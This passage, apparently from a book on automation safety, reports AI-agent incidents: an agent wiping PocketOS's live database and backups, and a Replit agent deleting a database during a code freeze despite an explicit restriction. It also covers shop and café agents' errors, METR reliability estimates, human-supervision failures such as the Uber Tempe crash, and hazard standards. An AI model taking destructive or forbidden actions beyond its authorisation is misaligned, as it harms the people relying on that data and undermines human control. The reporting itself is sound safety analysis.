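The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer versions of Claude and better tools. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and the instructions required the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the compulsory checks among its most effective changes and compared them to workplace checklists. But the checks alone did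 not cause the improvement, since the company had changed the models, tools and instructions at about the same time.

Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. The manager was supposed to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, neither agent objected until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A second check is of little use if it is likely to fail in the same way as the first, which is also why an aircraft needs vanes that fail independently.

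The agents still needed a lot of human help in the second phase, and Anthropic had not given the shopkeeper a way to pay for goods on its own. Andon Labs has since given agents more freedom. One agent based on Claude opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 without scheduling anyone to work on opening day, but found an employee at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

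Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that month, with an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of supplies. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that the agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the agent also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. On some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

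Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the likely cause was the agent's limited context window, the amount of text that a language model can work with at once. When older orders drop out of the window, the agent has no record of having placed them. If this explanation is right, the café had much the same problem as Beer Game players who forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. Requiring the agent to check an ordinary database of open orders before buying anything would probably prevent many of these errors.

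### A deleted database

Some mistaken actions cannot be reversed. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted all the live data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single command to Railway, the company that stored the data, and the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the command also destroyed the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

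The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only this copy, and it did not check. Removing unwanted test data is routine, but this command affected data that customers relied on.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface deleted the data without asking for confirmation, and Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the originals. The agent also had access to credentials with broad permissions. A person who made the same false assumption could have destroyed the data just as quickly. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

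Most of the details come from Crane, who had lost data and was angry with both suppliers. He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. That text is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model explaining a mistake writes a plausible explanation that may not match the calculation behind the mistake. The record of commands sent to Railway is more reliable.

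The PocketOS deletion was also close to being an unauthorised action, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but the agent seems mainly to have been wrong about what its command would affect. A case from July 2025 was more clearly unauthorised. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze, despite an explicit restriction on making changes.

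### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

An agent that arranges a shipment may have to read an email, look up an address, compare carriers, book a truck and fill in customs forms. If it has the same chance of getting each step right, and one uncorrected error spoils the whole task, its chance of success is:

chance of success = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

An agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

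The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but real tasks often break both assumptions. If the agent finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks without an uncorrected error. Checking therefore helps a lot, as long as the agent can still undo the mistake. Errors may also come in groups, as when an agent misreads a date format and gets every date wrong in one job and none in the next. More jobs then finish without errors than if the same number of errors were independent, but each failed job tends to contain more of them.

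METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how reliability declines as tasks get longer. It gives models software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The longer figure was very uncertain, with a range from under 2 hours to more than 20. Newer models can complete longer tasks.

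If errors were equally likely in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half for this model. METR's estimate was less than a third of that, probably because difficulty depends on more than length. A model may fail at a tricky 30-minute task and succeed at a straightforward four-hour one. Most freight companies would find even an 80% success rate far too low for unsupervised work. But METR's tasks are about software, and booking a familiar route may be much easier.

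### What the public knows about warehouses, ports and freight

The best-known warehouse case is a fire at Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, on 16 July 2021. Ocado is an online supermarket whose robots drive across a large grid and lift groceries out of the boxes stacked beneath it. Ocado said the fire "appears to have been caused by the collision of three bots on the grid", according to Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*.

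London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) says that about 800 employees left the building before firefighters arrived and that there were no reports of injuries. About 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Ocado cancelled thousands of orders, although it told Retail Insight Network that the damage covered less than 1% of the grid. Ocado Group (2021) reported that the site had been operating again since 18 July.

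Nobody has published a detailed explanation of why the robots collided. The control software may have sent them to the same place, or a mechanical fault may have kept one from stopping. *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC*, in Logistics Matters (2021), reported 11 days later that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 126* nevertheless lists the fire as harm from an AI system, based on press reports. The fire shows that a collision between small robots can endanger hundreds of people, but it is weak evidence that AI made a careless decision.

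Other cases are also hard to classify. In December 2018, 24 employees of an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey went to hospital after an automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent. The machine may have had no way to detect the can. In the same year Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, switched to new operating software, and the resulting problems delayed trucks and diverted ships for months. That was a failure of ordinary software, so, like the 737 MAX, it is an example of automated control rather than of AI.

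The record is incomplete because most reporting rules depend on the harm, not its cause. American employers must tell the workplace safety regulator about a death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. British employers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous events, including some fires. A report may mention a robot but include no analysis of its software. Driverless trucks on public roads are an exception, since US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes.

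A freight agent that books the wrong truck or orders 1,100 surplus units will not normally trigger any of these rules. The customer may complain and the companies may settle the cost privately, but they have little reason to publish what happened. The incidents that become public tend to involve a fire, an injury, or a founder angry enough to write about it online. The small number of known cases therefore does not show that freight agents rarely make mistakes, or that serious mistakes are common. Even a complete list would not give an error rate without the number of bookings that went well. The companies' systems probably already record both bookings and corrections, so the companies could calculate the rate themselves.

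## When a person is supposed to step in

Many people want a person to monitor automated systems and take over when errors like these occur. This only helps if the person notices the error in time to correct it, and experiments and crash investigations show that people often don't, even when monitoring is their job.

### Why supervisors lose skill and attention

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

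Someone who takes over from an automated system needs practised skills, but automation removes the practice. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants often came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. Nobody has that time in an emergency, which is also when the work is hardest. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least experience.

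Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with the kind of thinking a supervisor needs most, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

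Attention is a separate problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and to report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 16% of them in the first half hour and 26% in the second.

Supervising a machine that usually works is harder still, because people start paying less attention to it. Researchers call this automation complacency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low.

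When the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the faults. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to attend to, as a driver with a phone always does. The experiment probably understates the problem on the road. Even its more reliable automation missed one fault in eight, while a car that makes a dangerous error once in thousands of miles gives its driver far less reason to keep watching.

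### How long it takes to take over

At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres every second, so it travels 58 metres if the driver takes two seconds to start braking. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined the results of 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator after telling them there was no hurry, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds to take over.

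| Takeover | Delay | Distance covered at 65 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average in Zhang and colleagues' review | 2.7 seconds | 79 metres |
| Eriksson and Stanton's median, with no other task | 4.6 seconds | 133 metres |
| Eriksson and Stanton's median, while reading | 6.1 seconds | 176 metres |
| Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver | 25.7 seconds | 745 metres |

People react faster when a crash is imminent, so the longer delays are a poor guide to how quickly they respond in emergencies. But a faster takeover is not necessarily better. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers who got five seconds' warning acted sooner than those who got seven, but generally handled the situation worse. Participants in most of these experiments also heard an alarm and knew researchers were testing them, whereas a driver whose car fails to detect a hazard may get no alarm.

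### The Uber crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg is the most thoroughly documented case of a human supervisor failing to step in. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself toward her at about 44 mph with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

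| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software expected or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected Herzberg by radar and calculated that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as a new, stationary object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as new again, and stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched several times between the same two predictions |
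| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as new and stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Calculated that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

Each time the system changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of her steady movement across the road. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian.

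Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required hard braking (more than 7 metres per second squared), the car waited a second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator that the wait had begun. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash completely. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

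The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but independent track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, produced broadly similar results.

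Because the car's own braking was delayed or switched off, the operator, Vasquez, was the main protection. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

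The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It treated Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same loop 73 times with the automation on. Uber had trained her for three weeks, never disciplined her, and rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

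Uber had also made Vasquez's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they checked some and found 18 operators using phones against the rules. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

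Uber had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It knew that pedestrians jaywalk, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this. Uber was therefore relying on operators to handle a common hazard that its software was not designed to account for.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg's decision to cross there was another factor, and drugs may have impaired her judgement.

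Prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, announced in March 2019 that they found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the backup driver, faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the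 Tempe crash, the updated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation was a weak test because engineers had changed the software with this crash in mind. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, took over Uber's self-driving unit in 2021.

### Recent crashes with a person at the wheel

The Tempe car was a prototype, but ordinary drivers now supervise automation they have bought. Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while they watch the road. In two crashes in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered before impact in either crash.

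On 24 February, a Ford Mach-E in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. The NTSB found that the infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver, who relied too much on the automation. BlueCruise has a camera that watches the driver's eyes, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so the driver could look away repeatedly without setting off the distraction alert.

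In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars while travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Its driver was impaired and probably using a phone. The camera could not distinguish between her looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it.

In both cases, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier. The swerving driver in San Antonio got past safely, while the one in Philadelphia lost control and hit the barriers. An alert person could therefore see the danger, but had very little time. The NTSB thought both situations were probably beyond the capability of the Fords' emergency braking, since the cars were moving fast at night towards stationary vehicles.

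Alcohol and drugs make it harder to draw a lesson from these crashes. Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. An impaired driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise. The San Antonio crash is the stronger evidence of complacency because the NTSB attributed the BlueCruise driver's failure to distraction and overreliance, and the impaired driver was in the stationary Honda.

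Professional operators also have trouble stepping in. Avride tests self-driving cars in Texas and carries passengers in Dallas through Uber's app. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 16 crashes in which Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic, or hit objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records one alleged minor injury and an operator in the driver's seat in every crash. Avride replied that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events, according to Carrier Management (2026).

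Avride later explained why its operators could not always help. In August it recalled the software in 223 vehicles because a car could swerve or merge suddenly without leaving a safe gap. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride wrote, says the software could make a wrong sideways move with high confidence, leaving the operator too little time to intervene. Even an attentive operator cannot correct an error that happens faster than they can react. Avride said that updates completed in April had fixed the problem and that it was adding a collision warning for operators in case the problem recurred.

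The 16 crashes do not show how often the operators intervened successfully, because crash reports cover only cases where an intervention failed or never came. A successful intervention leaves at most an entry in the company's records. Avride checked its records of near misses and takeovers during the inquiry, but its recall report gives no totals.

Economist Enterprise, part of The Economist Group, surveyed more than 1,000 specialists in transport policy, infrastructure, manufacturing and technology in ten countries and published the results in July 2026. Piovaccari and Mannes reported for Reuters that 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading safety problem. Only 3% named mechanical failure, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Road safety*.

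The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey and benefits from a finding that mechanical parts are rarely at fault. The larger limitation is that the survey collected specialists' opinions rather than crash counts. British Safety Council's *Distraction from driver-assistance tech emerges as leading road safety risk, study warns* says misuse has "overtaken" mechanical failure, but a single survey cannot show a change over time.

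### Whether the nearest person takes too much of the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when automation fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator takes the blame to protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced heavy criticism although their control room had given them misleading information.

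The Tempe crash fits her argument in that only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, even though Uber's managers had removed the second operator, neglected the camera recordings and accepted the delay in braking. In experiments, people blamed drivers more than automated cars when both made mistakes, which suggests that juries might do the same.

Elish's argument does not require operators to be innocent. Vasquez knew the rule about phones, broke it for the whole trip, and could probably have prevented the death by looking up, so a critic could argue that she deserved much of the blame and was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber could expect some of its 254 operators in Tempe to stop paying attention, whoever they were. Punishing one of them does little to protect the next pedestrian, because only the company could change the cars and the supervision.

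The nearest person does not always take all the blame. In August 2025 a jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a form of driver assistance, killed a woman after the driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, which was ordered to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. Civil courts can divide responsibility this way, but a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty.

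### What might make human supervision work

Driver monitoring is the most direct remedy, but its value depends on how well the system detects distraction. A system that reacted to repeated glances would very likely have caught Vasquez, who looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes before the crash. The flaws in Ford's camera show how a weaker system can miss the same behaviour. The NTSB has asked for federal performance standards and better detection of distraction.

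Even good attention warnings may improve drivers' behavior more than their awareness of the road. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. The drivers received nearly 3,900 warnings and quickly learned to respond to them. But a driver can respond by touching the wheel without thinking about the road, and the study did not show that the warnings prevented crashes.

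Training helps when people don't understand a system, which is common. A survey by the British consultancy DG Cities found that 40% of drivers did not get enough information about assistance systems when they bought a car, and that some sales staff exaggerated what the systems could do, according to Auto Express. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 65% of specialists thought advertising might also exaggerate what the systems could do, according to The Brake Report.

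Training does much less for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people who had seen an automated adviser make mistakes during training checked its later advice more carefully than people who had only heard that it could, but even they did not check everything they should have.

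Clear limits on use reduce how much the supervisor has to do. The simplest is a speed limit. At the 25 mph limit that Uber adopted after the crash, a car travels 22 metres during a two-second delay instead of 58. The NTSB found that in the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or soften the impact if the car had been travelling at the posted limit. Limits work best when the software enforces them. Uber's cars could not start driving themselves outside mapped routes, for instance, but the company left its operators to decide whether the weather was too bad for self-driving.

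Designers can also give the person more time. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, normally requires a car to keep driving safely for at least ten seconds after it prompts its driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop. Ten seconds is far longer than drivers take on average, although Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver would have missed the deadline. The extra time helps only if the car detects soon enough that a person needs to take over, which neither Uber's nor Avride's software did.

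The last option is to remove the supervisor. The car then has to handle every emergency itself, even if it can ask a remote assistant for advice. This avoids complacency but loses the corrections an attentive person would have made. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the car errs and how often people would have caught the errors. A company could estimate both by replaying each takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done alone.

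Office work gives people more time to step in than driving does, because a booking can wait for approval, but the person approving it may still not read it properly. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about prescriptions. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so dismissing them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one. A freight planner who approves 300 correct bookings a day may well approve an incorrect one too. Showing the planner only the unusual bookings, such as a shipment of vaccines on a truck without refrigeration, would probably be more useful, provided that the software can recognise them.

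### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely. The article specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

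Article 14 covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, so it will affect many control rooms. It does not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws.

The duty to make oversight effective requires more than having someone present, and a provider that gave an operator one second to react would struggle to meet it. But knowing about automation bias does little to protect an operator from it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

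In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research shows they do badly. These policies can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame to the people overseeing it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A control room could test its oversight by introducing faults in a simulator at unannounced times and counting how many the operators catch.

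## Finding the hazards and arguing that the system is safe

Human supervisors miss errors, so before a machine starts work, engineers look for ways it could hurt someone and set requirements to prevent that harm. In many industries, they must also write an argument that the machine is safe enough, so that other people can check their reasoning.

Suppose a company wants a driverless forklift to carry pallets along a warehouse aisle where people on foot pick goods from the racks. It travels at up to 2 metres per second, slightly faster than a brisk walk. A laser scanner covers a horizontal plane about 20 cm above the floor, and the forklift brakes for anything in that plane. The scanner cannot detect anything higher up, so the forklift also has a camera and a neural network to detect people.

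### A hazard analysis of the forklift

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA covers accidents in which every component works as designed, as well as those in which something breaks.

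One of their examples is a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, so the rental cars would not start at port, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA begins with the loss people want to prevent, which in the warehouse is a person's injury or death. The team then names the hazards, meaning conditions of the whole system that would lead to that loss in the worst circumstances. The forklift has at least two: moving too close to a person and dropping its load near one. Brake failure is a possible cause of the first hazard, not a hazard itself. A team that started with brake failure might overlook the ways a forklift with perfect brakes could hit someone.

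The team turns each hazard into a rule for the whole system, such as "the forklift must keep a minimum distance from people while it is moving". It then draws a diagram of who or what controls the forklift, from the warehouse manager down to the brakes, and what information comes back. The team considers four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. The table lists these for the command to brake.

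| Type of error | Example | Resulting requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The controller does not brake for a worker in its path | Brake for any person in the path within 7 metres |
| Wrongly given | The controller brakes hard and a pallet slides off onto a worker beside the forklift | When loaded, slow down by no more than 1 metre per second every second |
| Badly timed | The controller brakes only when the worker is 2 metres away | Start braking within half a second of a person coming within 7 metres |
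| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes while the worker is still in front | Keep the brakes on until the path has been clear for 3 seconds |

If the forklift and a person walking towards it start less than 7 metres apart, they can meet while the forklift is still moving. At full speed, the forklift covers 1 metre in the half second before it starts braking and another 2 metres in the two seconds it needs to stop. In those 2.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the other 4 metres. At the end of the aisle, where the racks might hide a person until they are 3 metres away, the same calculation gives a speed limit of a little under 0.9 metres per second.

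In the last step, the team looks for what could cause each unsafe command. The controller might not brake because a worker has climbed onto the bottom shelf and is leaning out above the scanner's plane, and the network labels the worker as part of the rack. Or someone might have switched off the scanner because it kept stopping the forklift for no reason. The team also looks for cases where the command is correct but has no effect, for example because the floor is oily.

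Leveson and Thomas describe an analysis by Nathaniel Peper, then a master's student at MIT, of large vehicles that carry aircraft parts around a factory. Workers steer these vehicles with handheld controls, and safety scanners are supposed to prevent collisions. The analysis took eight specialists three weeks and about 300 hours of work. They found that a vehicle could run with its scanners off without alerting the next operator. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed scanners that were holding up production. The motors also could not sense resistance, so a vehicle that hit an undetected obstacle would keep pushing at full force. The team proposed a warning light or sound for disabled scanners and discussed motors that would stop when they met resistance.

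Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA has found every cause of accidents that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, so comparisons by other researchers are more convincing. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) tested STPA on a car's collision avoidance system alongside FMEA, an older method that considers how each component could fail. Both methods found almost all the types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures, so the forklift's makers would have good reason to use both.

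Engineers now also use STPA for robots that work close to people, as in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). But the method considers only the worst case and gives no probabilities. It can show that the forklift must brake for a leaning worker, but not how reliably the forklift will.

### Integrity levels

Functional safety deals with reliability. It is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies to equipment including gas burners, railway signalling and devices that warn crane operators of an overload (IEC, 2022).

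The standard defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, for protective functions. Engineers choose a function's level by comparing the risk without it to the risk they will tolerate. For example, IEC describes a machine that would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection. A function that reduced the risk by a factor of 80 would lower this to about once in 800 years. This function would be SIL 1, the lowest level, which IEC uses for reductions by a factor of 10 to 100.

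Those factors apply to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. For functions that act often or continuously, like the forklift's braking for people, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The table shows these limits from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The last column applies the highest permitted rate to a fleet of 50 forklifts that each run 6,000 hours a year.

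| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures in the fleet at the highest permitted rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 a year |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in about 3 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in about 33 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in about 333 years |

A dangerous failure is a fault that would keep the protection from working if someone needed it. It causes an injury only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the fault. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires systems that detect people to have a reliability roughly equivalent to SIL 2.

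These rates cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. IEC distinguishes these from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance. Engineers can estimate how often relays wear out, but a design mistake has no comparable failure rate, because it is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to the related standard for machinery, says that the hourly limits apply to random hardware failures.

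Systematic failures are common. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. The main cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes made after the system entered service in 20%, and design in 15%. The sample is small, but it suggests that engineers often build systems that meet a faulty specification. IEC 61508 is meant to prevent systematic failures by requiring competent staff, documented work at every stage, and stricter checks at higher safety integrity levels.

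### Why a neural network does not fit

A neural network can fail to recognise a worker even when every chip in the forklift is working. Suppose the forklift passes a worker leaning out from a shelf once every 10 hours, and the network detects 99.9% of these workers. The forklift would then fail to brake for a person once every 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the highest rate that SIL 2 permits for hardware faults. The certificate for the electronics would still be correct, because it does not cover recognition errors.

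The usual checks against systematic failures do not work well either. In ordinary software, an inspector can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A neural network may have millions of numerical weights, and no particular weight carries out the requirement to brake for a leaning worker.

Testers also measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run, to find code that nobody has tested. But a neural network uses all its neurons for every image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty aisle would be enough, even though that test wouldn't show whether the network can detect people.

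Duplication, another standard remedy, helps less with neural networks than with relays, which rarely wear out at the same time. Two copies of a network share every weakness, and two different networks may share some if their developers trained them on similar images.

Functional safety still matters for a machine with learned software, because its brakes, wiring and processors can fail. Designers often leave the most critical protection to conventional parts, such as the forklift's scanner or a separate runtime monitor. This works only for hazards that those parts can detect, and the scanner cannot detect the worker on the shelf.

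### Standards written for these errors

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality, which covers harm from equipment that works as built. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can justify the remaining risk. Once the hazard analysis includes a worker on the shelf, that is a known hazardous situation. Nobody can list the unknown ones, so the standard relies on varied tests and monitoring after release.

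In December 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically about AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a learned component, including how engineers choose and check the training data and what evidence they need to show that the component meets its safety requirements. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be published faster than a full ISO standard when an industry needs guidance.

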